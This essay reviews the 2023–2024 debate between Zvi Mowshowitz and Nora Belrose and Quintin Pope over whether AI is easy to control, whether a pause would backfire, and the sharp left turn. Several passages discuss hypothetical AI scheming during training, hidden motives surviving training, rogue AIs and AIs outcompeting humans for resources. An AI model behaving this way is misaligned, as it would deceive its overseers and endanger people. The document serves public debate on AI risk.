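# Zvi Mowshowitz's Responses to Nora Belrose's Essays on AI Optimism

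## The two writers, the three essays and the record of the exchange

Between September 2023 and February 2024, the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose published three essays on whether advanced artificial intelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe. She wrote two of them with another researcher, Quintin Pope. They thought the danger was small, and Belrose argued separately that halting AI development would increase it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, rejected their central claims. Their disagreement is part of a wider debate, which intensified after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, about whether the methods that make chatbots helpful and mostly harmless will keep working once AI systems become much more capable than the people who train them.

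Belrose wrote her essay on a pause in response to an open letter that called for one, and she and Pope wrote the last of the three essays in response to a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. None of the three was addressed to Mowshowitz, and much of what he wrote about Belrose concerns her posts on Twitter.

### The writers

When the essays appeared, Belrose was working at the non-profit research group EleutherAI on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A blog host who ran her pause essay as a guest post introduced her as someone with "significant concerns about risks from AI" who still thought a pause would be a mistake.

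In *AI #48*, a January 2024 issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz quotes Belrose calling herself a "Dennettian neo-behaviorist", after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. She starts from what a system does, and assumes inner structures such as goals only where they help to predict its behaviour. Many of Mowshowitz's fears are about motives that good behaviour might hide, so the two could draw different conclusions from the same well-behaved chatbot.

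Pope helped develop shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of tendencies that training builds up, each active in particular contexts. He also won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, with an essay arguing that human evolution is no guide to how AI will develop.

Mowshowitz comes from outside machine learning. He once worked briefly in research and development at Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter covers new products, lawsuits, regulation and jokes as well as the danger of extinction. In *AI #46*, also from January 2024, he wrote that he supports almost every form of progress and growth, and that the most important of his few exceptions is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *AI #41* (2023) he said he did not expect AGI within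 the next few years, though he added that nobody could be entirely certain.

### The terms

An AI system is *aligned* if it has goals and values that its makers, or humanity at large, would endorse. Users could trick GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, into producing harmful text, and some people took that as proof that it was misaligned. Belrose thought they were confusing alignment with robustness against manipulation, since even the best people can be tricked. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it was.

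*Control* is the ability to shape, monitor and correct what an AI does. Belrose and Pope use the word broadly enough to include training a system to have good values. Their claim that AI is easy to control is therefore also a claim about alignment, and it is bolder than the claim that engineers will always be able to switch a machine off.

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument is about such systems, but none existed in 2023, so both sides had to reason from weaker ones.

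The main evidence from those weaker systems came from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that score well. Belrose credits the method with turning ungovernable language models into useful assistants. Mowshowitz accepts that it changes behaviour but doubts that it changes anything deeper than behaviour. In *AI #46*, he argues that a model trained this way learns to respond in ways that people rate well, which gives no assurance about what it will do once its situation and capabilities change.

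*p(doom)* is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people with the same estimate may have different disasters in mind.

### The three essays

Belrose published *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on 16 September 2023. She argued that a moratorium on training more capable AI would raise the risk of catastrophe, because safety researchers would have only older models to test their ideas on, chips would keep improving, and development would move to places where developers are less careful. She also thought alignment research was going well, partly because engineers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain.

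Belrose and Pope's *AI is easy to control* followed around the end of November 2023. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #41*, they argued that existing techniques already teach AI systems human values and common sense, and that engineers can examine an AI, choose all its inputs, and do things to it that would be illegal to do to a human. They put the existential risk from AI at about 1%.

That summary comes from an opponent, and it seems to misunderstand Belrose and Pope on one point. Mowshowitz explains "white box" access, the ability to see and alter a model's internal numbers, as a chance to examine the components of its calculation. But Pope, replying to a different critic, wrote that the white-box argument had almost nothing to do with examining a network to understand it. He and Belrose meant that a training procedure with access to the internals steers a system better than one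 without it, even if the person running the procedure does not understand how the system works.

Belrose and Pope wrote together again in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published on 27 February 2024. The essay is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Some writers infer that scheming is likely because there are more possible schemers than possible honest systems. Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, we should expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and learn nothing general, which is not what happens.

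### What Mowshowitz answered, and how

Mowshowitz's one sustained exchange with either author was with Pope, and it began before *AI is easy to control* came out. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* addressed Pope's prize-winning essay, which disputed the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might leap ahead and leave behind the methods that had kept it aligned. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards and who mostly don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Pope attributed the human leap to culture, which let people pass on part of what they had learned, an enormous gain over starting afresh each generation. AI developers already carry learning over from one system to the next, so in his view they have no comparable gain still to come.

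Mowshowitz answered that if human civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would find that history reassuring about AI. The actual history, he argued, must therefore count as at least somewhat worrying, whatever its mechanism. This argument is sound, but it shows only that evolution is some evidence about AI, and Pope could accept that while still thinking the evidence very weak.

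Mowshowitz also raised an objection that bears more directly on the later essays. Pope argued that alignment techniques work across a variety of present systems and should therefore carry over to future ones. Mowshowitz allowed that this was some evidence, since the opposite finding would have been bad news. But he and others expect advances in capabilities to make the techniques fail, and success at present levels of capability does not count against that expectation. He ended by granting that Pope had drawn some good distinctions between evolution and AI, including details that Mowshowitz had not considered.

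Pope wrote a detailed reply, and Mowshowitz answered it. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *AI #41*, Mowshowitz later said he had spent hours working out Pope's arguments, many more writing a response longer than the original essay, and hours again on Pope's reply, to which he returned questions and possible cruxes (points on which one of them might change his mind). Pope did not continue the exchange. Mowshowitz said that was fine, but he did not know what else someone trying to understand was supposed to do.

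This history explains the unusual form of his answer to *AI is easy to control*, which appeared on 7 December 2023 in *AI #41* and runs to roughly 1,300 words. He wrote that the case seemed "utterly wrong to me on so many levels" and that he did not know where to begin, so he declined to go through it point by point. He said that he strongly disagreed with the core claims, that Belrose and Pope had found some marginal reasons for hope, and that he had set out his own reasons for pessimism elsewhere. He did ask what one would have to believe to arrive at 1%. For a detailed rebuttal, he pointed to a LessWrong response by the researcher Steven Byrnes, with which he mostly agreed.

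Mowshowitz objected to the authors' manner as well as their arguments. He thought they presented their conclusions as obvious, treated every objection as foolish, and constantly accused critics of misunderstanding or misrepresenting them. In the same passage he praised them for making real arguments, which he thought far better than the personal attacks he was used to from people who dismiss the risk. He thought a conversation was worth trying, especially in person, but wrote that he did not "see much hope for further written exchange".

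A commenter on *AI #41* thought Mowshowitz was applying a double standard. The commenter wrote that being told they just don't get it was exactly what many people experienced when they argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky had called Pope's critique of him too long to read, and his colleague Nate Soares had responded to *AI is easy to control* after only skimming it. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares had made a mistake, but denied that people in his own circle behaved this way to nearly the same degree.

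They were partly talking about different people, since Mowshowitz had a whole community in mind and the reader meant its two most prominent pessimists. On the narrower comparison, the reader seems to me right, or at least closer to right. Pope had given Mowshowitz a detailed reply, and Yudkowsky had given Pope very little, although another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had looked over someone else's long answer to Pope and called it pretty decent. Mowshowitz's complaint also has some basis. When Pope corrected that other critic about white boxes, he began by saying that he had only briefly skimmed the criticism, then told its author that he had "completely misunderstood" the point.

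In January 2024 Mowshowitz responded to Belrose's claim on Twitter that "alien shoggoths", a nickname for inhuman minds behind a chatbot's friendly surface, were about as likely to arise in neural networks as Boltzmann brains. Boltzmann brains are minds that form by chance from randomly moving particles. He remarked in *AI #46* that people sometimes call him and Yudkowsky overconfident, but that the two of them are never as confident as that. Yudkowsky replied to Belrose, and the discussion went wrong in what Mowshowitz called the usual ways. Mowshowitz now judged text exchanges among these people "pretty doomed" and had more hope for a recorded audio conversation. The researcher Andrew Critch believed that Yudkowsky would accept Belrose's arguments if he really understood them. Mowshowitz doubted it, but thought it equally possible that he was missing something himself or that Critch and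 Belrose were missing the objection.

A week later, on 18 January, Mowshowitz gave Belrose her own section in *AI #48*. It responds to a Twitter thread about whether training would ever produce an AI that plans towards outcomes in the world, rather than to any of the three essays. At roughly 4,000 words, including quotations, it is about three times as long as his answer to *AI is easy to control*. He called Belrose and Pope "pretty much the closest thing we have to Worthy Opponents", because they made definite claims and built models that might contain insights he lacked. He went through the thread post by post, sometimes guessing what Belrose meant before reading her explanation, and admitted that he had misread one of her posts until he saw the next.

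Belrose wrote that any reward signal is only a stand-in for what people want, so an AI devoted to maximising it would be misaligned. Mowshowitz agreed and wished more people would accept this. She proposed training friendly dispositions directly into the system, which she thought easy and robust. He could not see how anyone would do that reliably, and said the plan sounded more doomed to him.

None of this can be a reply to the essay on counting arguments, which came out almost six weeks later. Mowshowitz addresses the pause essay in *AI #41* only through a related tweet from Belrose to Yo Shavit, who worked at OpenAI. In it, she wrote that trying to prevent misaligned AIs was hopeless and that any serious attempt would have increased the risk of tyranny. Her other posts in these newsletters are also replies to other people, namely Yudkowsky, Critch and the researcher Jessica Taylor, and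 Mowshowitz comments on them as a third party.

In *AI #41* Mowshowitz said that repeating his explanations was "continuously getting less fun", though he kept doing it, partly to find better ways of putting them and partly in the hope of reaching new people. A clip of him discussing his p(doom) had just circulated on Twitter, and people who knew his writing had criticized him for not justifying the number. By the end of the January section in *AI #48*, he planned to scale back such analyses unless they began to make progress.

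Mowshowitz and Belrose had apparently never debated each other directly by then. He still wrote of meeting her or Pope as something yet to happen. He suspected they would have a chance of understanding one another if they set aside enough time, preferably in the same room, and said he might try harder to arrange it at some point.

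## Whether AI is easy to control, and what a 1% risk assumes

Belrose and Pope based their argument in *AI is easy to control* on a comparison with raising children. Parents and teachers can shape a child only from the outside, by setting an example and rewarding or punishing behavior. These methods are crude, yet most people grow up to share the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. AI developers can use versions of the same methods, and Belrose and Pope argued that developers also have much better ones.

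### The argument for easy control

The most important of these is the training procedure itself. A neural network is a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. In training, the network produces an output, and a formula gives that output a score, the loss, which is higher the further the output is from what the developers wanted. The procedure then works out, for every weight at once, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. This rate of change is the weight's gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

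new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

In gradient descent, a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.001 lower a weight by 0.002. Training repeats these small updates over an enormous number of examples.

Nobody can adjust a brain the way gradient descent adjusts a network. A parent who wants a kinder child can't calculate which connections between neurons to strengthen, and the child may do the opposite of what it is told out of rebellion. Belrose and Pope thought gradient descent would even remove a hidden plot. If part of a network were planning to kill its makers, that part would not be helping with the task, so training would gradually dismantle it and reuse its weights for the task.

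Developers also choose all of a model's inputs. They can place it in a simulated situation, record what it does, reset its memory and rerun the test with one detail changed. A psychologist cannot make a volunteer forget the previous trial, and many experiments routinely run on AI systems would be illegal on people.

The last part of Belrose and Pope's argument is that human values are fairly simple and that a model learns them early in training. If so, an AI would have decent values before it was capable of doing great harm, and losing control of it later would be less of a disaster. Pope had already argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the way people form their values is not that complex.

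Belrose and Pope applied these arguments to superhuman AI too. They expected each generation of controllable systems to help control the next, and saw no obvious point at which this would have to stop. One reader replied that it depends on what "control" means. The approach may keep working if each generation really shares its makers' values. But if developers only monitor a system closely enough to get useful work out of it safely, the approach can fail as soon as the work becomes too difficult for people to check.

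### How fair Mowshowitz's summary was

Mowshowitz covered the essay in one paragraph of *AI #41*. He misread "white box" but accurately described the advantages over human upbringing, and he noticed that Belrose and Pope made two claims. They thought that developers would keep control of AI, and that AI would absorb human values well enough for things to go well even without control.

Mowshowitz overstates how well aligned Belrose and Pope think people are. He describes them as believing that humans are well aligned with their real values, but they wrote that human alignment is highly imperfect and that lots of people are selfish when they can get away with it. Their argument depends on this, because the failures of ordinary upbringing were their reason for preferring a method that works directly on the network.

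Mowshowitz's complaint about their manner seems to apply more to the quarrels around the essay than to the essay itself. They wrote with confidence, but they put off answering the pessimists' arguments until a later document and called an AI takeover a tail risk worth considering.

### Byrnes's critique and Belrose's reply

Mowshowitz said he mostly agreed with Steven Byrnes's critique, without saying which parts he rejected. Byrnes accepted that engineers can see and adjust every weight in a network, and that nobody can do the same with even a mouse's brain, but he said it might take decades to explain why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana". Nate Soares made a similar point in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, where he called access to the weights a reason for hope but thought the slow progress of interpretability undermined that hope. Belrose and Pope's argument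 does not require anyone to understand the network. But gradient descent corrects only what affects the loss, so developers need another way to check whether other problems have survived training.

Byrnes's main technical objection was that the essay relies on the properties of current language models. He expected the most powerful future systems to be more like brains and to keep learning while they worked. Controlling what such a system perceives might not give much control over what it thinks, since a person can have an important idea about string theory while staring into space. People can also have a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He found many of the optimistic arguments plausible for future AI trained like current language models, but also many of the pessimistic ones.

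Speaking only for herself, Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. She thought it would hold for almost any system that developers align by adjusting its internals directly. She said developers could include continuous learning in their experiments, interrupt a system's reasoning, make it explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state. She also saw no reason to expect the human reward system to remove all secret desires.

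This is a good answer to the claim that the essay becomes irrelevant once AI stops resembling a chatbot. It is weaker on secret desires. If a learning process can leave a hidden motive in place for years, we need some reason to think gradient descent would not. Gradient descent adjusts weights directly, but that alone does not prove it would leave no hidden motive.

Byrnes also doubted that the simplicity of human values was much help. He agreed that people's inborn drives are probably simple, perhaps a few hundred lines of code for the part related to compassion, but nobody knows what those lines are. RLHF learns what adults approve of, not the drives themselves. He compared this to learning someone's sense of humour without learning what makes the brain produce laughter. He was willing to believe that RLHF captures adult preferences well, but he wanted Belrose and Pope to argue for that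 directly.

### What training teaches a model

The claim that training dismantles a hidden plot came up again in January 2024, when Mowshowitz discussed Belrose's Twitter posts in *AI #48*. He noticed that she often argued that some behaviour never helps to lower the loss and the weights behind it could be doing something useful, so training will remove it. He doubted the first premise. A model that predicts human writing has to predict characters who pursue goals, so some ability to represent planning does lower the loss. Once the model has that ability, it or its user can apply it elsewhere. He also thought it was hard to make models forget things even when researchers tried.

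Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this with the brain. Every computation in a brain uses energy, but the pressure to save energy never left people with only the desire to spread their genes. A standard neural network multiplies all its numbers at every step whether or not they are needed, so he thought the pressure to remove anything was even weaker.

Belrose partly accepted this. She agreed that a system that predicts people well enough will, in some circumstances, behave as people would, and said that language models generally do. This does not make such a system a plotter, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being one. But the machinery for plotting could survive training because it is useful for something else, which makes the argument that training would remove it much weaker.

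Yudkowsky asked Belrose where he could find the methods that make friendly behaviour "easy to learn". She pointed him to a public code library for training models on human preferences. He asked whether she just meant that current AI is fairly good at predicting what makes users click thumbs-up. She replied that models follow habits that people tend to like, rather than predicting the click and then pursuing it, and that such a system would not tamper with its ratings if it got the chance.

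Mowshowitz found this somewhat hopeful, because a system running on habits is less likely to look for ways to influence its raters or take over the computer that records their scores. But training still selects the habits by their ratings, so it will favour what people approve of over what is good for them when the two differ. He also expected habits to give way to deliberate strategy at some larger scale, much as top athletes eventually have to relearn basic skills from first principles to keep improving. He did not say whether AI had already reached that scale, and good behaviour from a model below it would be consistent with both his view and Belrose's.

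In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz discussed the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that techniques such as RLHF protect users against accidental harm but cannot stop a determined attacker, who can pay someone to train the safeguards out of a model. Mowshowitz agreed that for openly released models this costs next to nothing. Belrose and Pope could count this in their favour, since it shows how easily training changes a model's behaviour. They similarly regarded jailbreaks, the tricks that users play to get forbidden answers, as another way for people to control an AI. But this gives control to whoever has the model and takes some away from the developer who wanted it to refuse.

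### Evolution and the sharp left turn

*AI is easy to control* also cites Pope's earlier essay on evolution as support. If AI did take a sharp left turn, tests on one generation would provide little evidence about the next.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives rough numbers for his view that culture caused the human leap. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Before culture, nearly all of this learning disappeared at death. If culture saves even one part in ten thousand of it, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than genes improve.

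Pope argued that to repeat this leap, an AI company would have to create a learner inside its training process whose aims didn't mention human values. He said it would also have to devote billions of times more effort to that learner than to the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. In practice, developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope compared evolution to a car company owned by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other manufacturers have nothing to learn when those cars explode.

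Mowshowitz was not so sure. In his response to Pope, he wrote that if such a company had dominated the market and built the world's best cars, that would be worrying evidence about how well companies avoid obvious dangers. He also asked why the company would have to create the inner learner deliberately, and why it would need billions of times more effort rather than just enough to outdo the process supervising it.

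Mowshowitz's response to Pope's own account of how AI might speed up was stronger. Pope allowed that AI systems could contribute to AI research or collect new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz thought both closely resembled people teaching other people. If an AI could do research as well as a human, and thousands of fast copies could work in parallel, he expected superintelligence within a few years at most.

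Pope replied that Mowshowitz was confusing a fast takeoff with a sharp left turn, which also requires existing alignment methods to stop working. Pope meant his list of conditions to describe what it would take to repeat evolution's leap, not everything that could make an AI misaligned. Mowshowitz conceded that he had not fully had this distinction in mind, but he still did not see why the parallel had to be so exact.

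Pope also gave reasons to think that alignment methods would still work in a fast takeoff. He listed eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better ways of choosing the size of a model. He expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance, and noted that the researchers who made the advances had not been trying to avoid one. The exceptions were techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, such as interpretability. He was more worried about AIs that keep refining their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values. He urged researchers to measure the conflicts, which was good advice because he had only predicted the results for the 88 pairs and had not tested them.

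Pope's answer was stronger on whether evolution is evidence at all. An observation supports a theory only if the theory makes that observation more likely. According to Pope, Soares believed that some general feature of learning processes produces sudden leaps, and that the human leap would have been very unlikely without it. Pope thought culture made the human leap almost certain whether or not any such feature existed.

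To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we initially give the general feature a 10% chance of being real, and that if it is real, the human leap was certain. If the leap had only a 10% chance of happening without the feature, seeing it should raise our estimate to about 53%. If it had a 99% chance, our estimate should rise only to 10.1%.

The calculation supports Mowshowitz's claim that human history must count as at least somewhat worrying, but on Pope's assumptions the effect is tiny. Pope said that, on his own view of how learning works, the slow, steady history Mowshowitz had imagined was almost impossible. In his follow-up comments, Mowshowitz accepted that if the human leap was sufficiently inevitable, there was no reason to cite it and both sides should discuss the underlying mechanisms, but he did not think it was quite that inevitable. He also thought people make smaller leaps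 of the same kind all the time, when they gain new powers in situations far from anything they grew up with.

I think Pope won this narrow argument. That removes one reason to expect alignment to fail, but it doesn't give us a positive reason to expect today's methods to work on systems much more capable than people.

### What the 1% covers

In *My Objections*, which came before the essay with Belrose, Pope put the probability of doom higher, at around 5%.

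The joint 1% figure covers less than many readers assumed. Byrnes had argued that even if the technical problem had an easy solution, somebody would still build a dangerous AI. They might want to win a war or make a discovery, trust a safeguard that didn't work, or just be curious. In the discussion under his critique, Belrose explained that the 1% excluded "misuse-flavored failure modes", so she had considered this part of his argument outside the scope of her reply. She added that good people have more or less kept bad people under control for millennia, and that she expected good AIs to do the same with rogue ones.

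She was replying to Byrnes's critique, apparently not to Mowshowitz. Her explanation still affects his argument, because he asked how anyone could arrive at a 99% chance of survival, and a 1% risk that leaves out misuse does not imply one. The exclusion is also rather broad, because it covers trusting a bad safeguard. That is more a mistake than a misuse, and an estimate of the danger from misaligned AI would normally include it.

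According to *AI #41*, the researcher Andrew Critch seemed essentially to agree with Belrose and Pope about control, and put the chance of losing control of the first such AI at 10%. He still put the chance of doom at 85%, because he expected people to mishandle their new power.

Mowshowitz made a similar objection. He wrote that a 1% risk would still be too low if AI were merely easy to control, because people would also have to choose wise things for it to do and settle into some lasting arrangement. He also worried about competition between AIs. He recognised that Belrose expected AI to take in human values too, but he thought that 99% survival required an optimistic answer at every step and at least one further assumption that she had not mentioned, though he did not identify it.

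He was also struck that she seemed to foresee no ethical problem with doing things to AIs that we would not do to people, including keeping them permanently under our control. This may be a safety problem as well as a moral one. Byrnes expected more and more people to feel that it is wrong to build only obedient AIs with no aims of their own, and some of those people may build AIs that do have their own aims.

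Mowshowitz gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose a good outcome requires five independent steps to go right, each with a 95% chance. The chance that all five go right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. To reach 99% overall, each step would need a chance of about 99.8%. Neither side proposed these steps or probabilities.

Belrose and Pope could reply that the steps are not independent. If the same discovery makes all five go right, or the same mistake makes all five go wrong, the chance that they all succeed could be as high as 95%. Some steps may also back each other up. On their account, an AI that escapes control should still have decent values, so a catastrophe requires both control and values to fail. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%.

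That is the most natural way to arrive at the 1% figure, but both protections come from the same training. If training fails to give an AI the values its makers intended, it may well fail to make the AI obedient too. If the two always fail together, the risk in this example goes back up to 10%.

Mowshowitz could see how someone who assigned approximately zero risk to all the steps might get to 1%. He also agreed that a 1% risk, if the number were accurate, would be acceptable given the alternatives.

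## Misaligned AIs, competition and the case for a pause

If misaligned AI is as unlikely to cause a catastrophe as Belrose thinks, halting AI development cannot prevent much. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that a halt would even make a catastrophe more likely. She wrote the essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI write. *Debate series* (2023), which announced the debate, noted that 30,000 people had signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause. The letter seemed unlikely to succeed, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk.

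### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose argued that nobody gets a complicated system exactly right on the first attempt, so engineers run it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to repeating this cycle on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments, and she thought little of it helped. The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers in a pause would still have had GPT-4, which was far more capable than anything their predecessors could study.

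Her next argument concerns speed. Belrose thought almost all the risk of a misalignment catastrophe came from a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so abruptly that nobody has time to correct it. Gradual progress leaves time for each generation of AIs to help align the next, and she expected it by default, since each further gain takes a much larger increase in computing power. But most proposals for a pause would stop the training of stronger models without stopping work on better chips. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, which gives four doublings in ten years and eight in twenty:

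2^(10/2.5) = 16 and 2^(20/2.5) = 256

When the pause ended, developers could use all of this improvement at once. The usual name for such a backlog is a hardware overhang.

The overhang may be less dangerous than it appears from these figures. Without a pause, developers would have had the same chips after ten years, plus ten years of better training methods. A pause could compress progress into a shorter time, but it would not necessarily make AI more capable than it would have become anyway. Sixteen times the computing power would also bring much less than sixteen times the capability, according to Belrose's own account of diminishing returns. Her worry about speed still holds, because even a modest jump leaves less time for correction if it comes all at once.

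Belrose thought a worldwide pause highly unlikely, because any country that stayed out, or joined and cheated, would gain enormous economic and military advantages. She did not find the ban on chemical weapons reassuring, since those weapons are far less useful than AGI would be. She therefore assumed that only some Western countries would pause. Governments elsewhere would invest heavily to get ahead, and the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for companies there, perhaps remotely. Illegal labs inside the pausing countries could rent computers abroad.

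As the other countries caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow and a slow, careful phase-out would become harder, making the sudden jump Belrose feared more likely. She also feared war, and quoted Yudkowsky's view that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. She admitted that parts of this scenario were probably wrong.

In a note she added to the essay, Belrose called her opposition to a pause "disjunctive", meaning that either of her two objections was enough. She thinks governments will probably never establish a global pause that achieves what its supporters want. Even if they could, she would oppose it, because the institutions enforcing it would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in itself.

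She developed that objection much less than the others, saying that she had no time to discuss it and referring readers to other contributors, including Pope. An authority that can inspect every large data centre and overrule any government would be very hard to remove if it turned oppressive. But how much this danger should count against a pause depends on what the pause would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause halves the risk from misaligned AI and adds one percentage point of risk from tyranny. If the risk from misaligned AI is 1%, the pause removes half a point of risk and adds a whole one. If it is 40%, the pause removes twenty points and still adds only one. Belrose and Mowshowitz could therefore agree about the dangers of a world authority and still reach opposite conclusions about a pause.

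### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered the essay directly later that month, in four short paragraphs of *AI #30* (2023). He agreed with commenters who thought Belrose had made every argument she could against a pause without trying to be balanced. He also endorsed the top comment, in which David Manheim, another contributor to the debate, accused her of attacking a straw man. In Mowshowitz's summary, Belrose argued that a real pause would be incomplete and badly run, so nobody should try for one.

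In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose rejected the charge. One defence of a limited pause was that it could be a stop-gap until stronger international regulation arrived. She replied that calling it a stop-gap did not mean the regulation would follow, and asked whether a pause without it would be worse than no pause. She was right that a pessimistic forecast about a policy does not misrepresent the policy. But the forecast was uncertain, and Mowshowitz had some evidence that political action was more feasible than pessimists assumed. Elsewhere in *AI #30*, though not in reply to Belrose, he discussed polls in which the public said it did not want superintelligent AI, and argued that politicians who acted on the danger would gain support. He warned that the pollsters had probably not worded their questions neutrally. Public opinion in one country is also weak evidence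 of whether rival governments would sign a treaty.

Mowshowitz thought Belrose's real reason for opposing a pause was her belief that alignment was going well. He called this a fundamental misunderstanding of the problem, because in his view success with current models is not progress on aligning much more capable ones. In the comments under the essay, Belrose had addressed a similar worry, that training only makes an AI play a nicer character without giving it the goals its makers intended. She wrote that to "internalize" a goal is roughly to keep pursuing it in new situations, so the question is how neural networks generalise, which researchers already know a fair bit about. Her definition makes the dispute easier to test, but no test on a weaker model can include the situation that worries Mowshowitz most, in which the AI is more capable than its overseers.

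Mowshowitz was especially sceptical of the claim that alignment researchers need the best available models. He argued that this justifies carrying on only if the current best model is both necessary and sufficient for good alignment work. If researchers learn too little from weaker models, they will probably also learn too little from the current one about the far stronger models to come, and if the current one is enough, a weaker one probably would be too. He also questioned whether a model that is both necessary and sufficient today would still be so in a few months.

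Belrose can reply that each model only has to teach researchers enough to align the next one. That is a good reply, but it works only if developers notice when a model has not taught them enough, and then stop. One reader of the newsletter pointed to a different weakness in Mowshowitz's position, writing that if alignment research can advance without the newest models, he should be reporting its breakthroughs every week instead of just focusing on a pause.

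Mowshowitz discussed when to stop improving models in *AI #41*, in a reply to Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, rather than to Belrose. Roon had written that studying increasingly powerful models would do more for safety than years of mathematics. Mowshowitz said he would support building and studying models step by step if that was safer than going slowly. He thought the best plan was probably to keep improving models up to some wisely chosen threshold, then stop and solve the safety problem while nobody pushed ahead. This works only if developers can collectively stop. If they would continue past the threshold anyway, racing towards it also makes things worse.

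Belrose's political argument makes such a stop look unlikely. If an arms race rules out a global pause now, it will probably rule one out later, when the potential gains are larger and the competitors are closer to them. She can accept this because she expects alignment to keep pace. Mowshowitz expects it to fall behind, so for him the same forecast is a reason to start building the ability to stop as early as possible.

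### Living with misaligned AIs

Belrose called preventing misaligned AIs hopeless and a threat to freedom in a tweet to Yo Shavit. Arvind Narayanan had argued that attackers can train their own unaligned models or modify existing ones, so people must prepare for a world with such models and should defend whatever attackers are likely to target. Shavit had come to agree, but thought it unfortunate. Belrose did not think it unfortunate, and wrote that there were always going to be misaligned AIs, "just like we have 'misaligned' humans".

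Mowshowitz asked what Belrose thought would happen with misaligned superintelligences on the loose, and whether the response at that stage would be less intrusive. This is a serious problem for the tyranny objection, because a government that refuses to inspect data centres today might demand far greater powers once a hostile AI had spread through them. But Belrose did not mention superintelligences in her tweet. Ordinary policing is the right response to a model that helps a scammer write fake websites, and Mowshowitz himself thought that bad actors' use of the open models of 2023 was highly manageable.

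In her reply to Byrnes, Belrose compared good AIs restraining rogue ones with good people restraining bad ones, and called human history strong evidence that this would work. Readers brought up the slave trade, the genocide of Native Americans and the conquistadors. Belrose still thought human history implied that the chance of doom from one actor's behaviour was far below 50%.

Human policing works partly because people have similar abilities. Even the most dangerous criminal has to sleep, needs accomplices and cannot make a thousand copies of himself. A rogue AI might escape all these limits. The good AIs could copy themselves too, and with more computing power they might well win. But copies of one model share its flaws, whereas one police officer's corruption may be little evidence that others are corrupt. Good people also restrain bad people largely to protect themselves, while good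 AIs would have to protect humans, a weaker group, even when they gained nothing by it. The analogy therefore depends on most powerful AIs being well aligned, which is much of what Belrose needs to prove.

Belrose's reply to Byrnes is also in tension with her fear of tyranny. She weakly expected defenders to have an advantage over attackers, mainly because she thought power would become more centralised. If centralised power is what restrains rogue AIs, then not pausing also risks tyranny.

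Belrose considered an explosive leap to superintelligence ludicrous, but she agreed that AI could go from matching professionals at nearly all mental work to being roughly five times better in less than a year. A reader objected that if AI advanced before it could spread through the economy, people would have no time to strengthen their defences. A year is also a short time for the cycle of testing and correction that her case against a pause depends on.

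### Competition without rogue AIs

Mowshowitz had another objection, which would apply even if no AI ever disobeyed its owner. In *AI #41* he argued that humans could perish even if someone solved alignment and gave the solution away. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Those who hand more and more power to their AIs outcompete those who do not.
2. AIs therefore end up in charge of almost everything, and compete with one another.
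3. AIs that seek resources and make sure that copies of themselves exist become more common, and get better at both over time.
4. Nothing in this competition protects humans, so they perish unless they manage to prevent it.

The first step is plausible. Once AI makes better and faster decisions than managers, a company that requires human approval for every decision will probably lose to one that does not. But laws can change this, just as they already forbid profitable shortcuts on safety.

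The third step works like natural selection, so it requires differences that copies inherit. If aligned AIs copy themselves exactly and guard against changes in their values, there are few differences to select among. An aligned AI could also gather resources as eagerly as any other and then spend them on people. But solving alignment might only mean that each AI faithfully serves its owner, and competing owners may not want their AIs to hold back.

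How fast this competition would harm people depends on how much looking after them slows an AI's growth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AIs which support people expand their resources by 10% a year, and that AIs which spare nothing for people expand theirs by 12%. If the second group starts with 1% of all resources, it catches up with the first after about 255 years. If it expands by 20% a year instead, it catches up after about 53. People would have time to change the rules in either case, but an economy run by AIs might move much faster than this.

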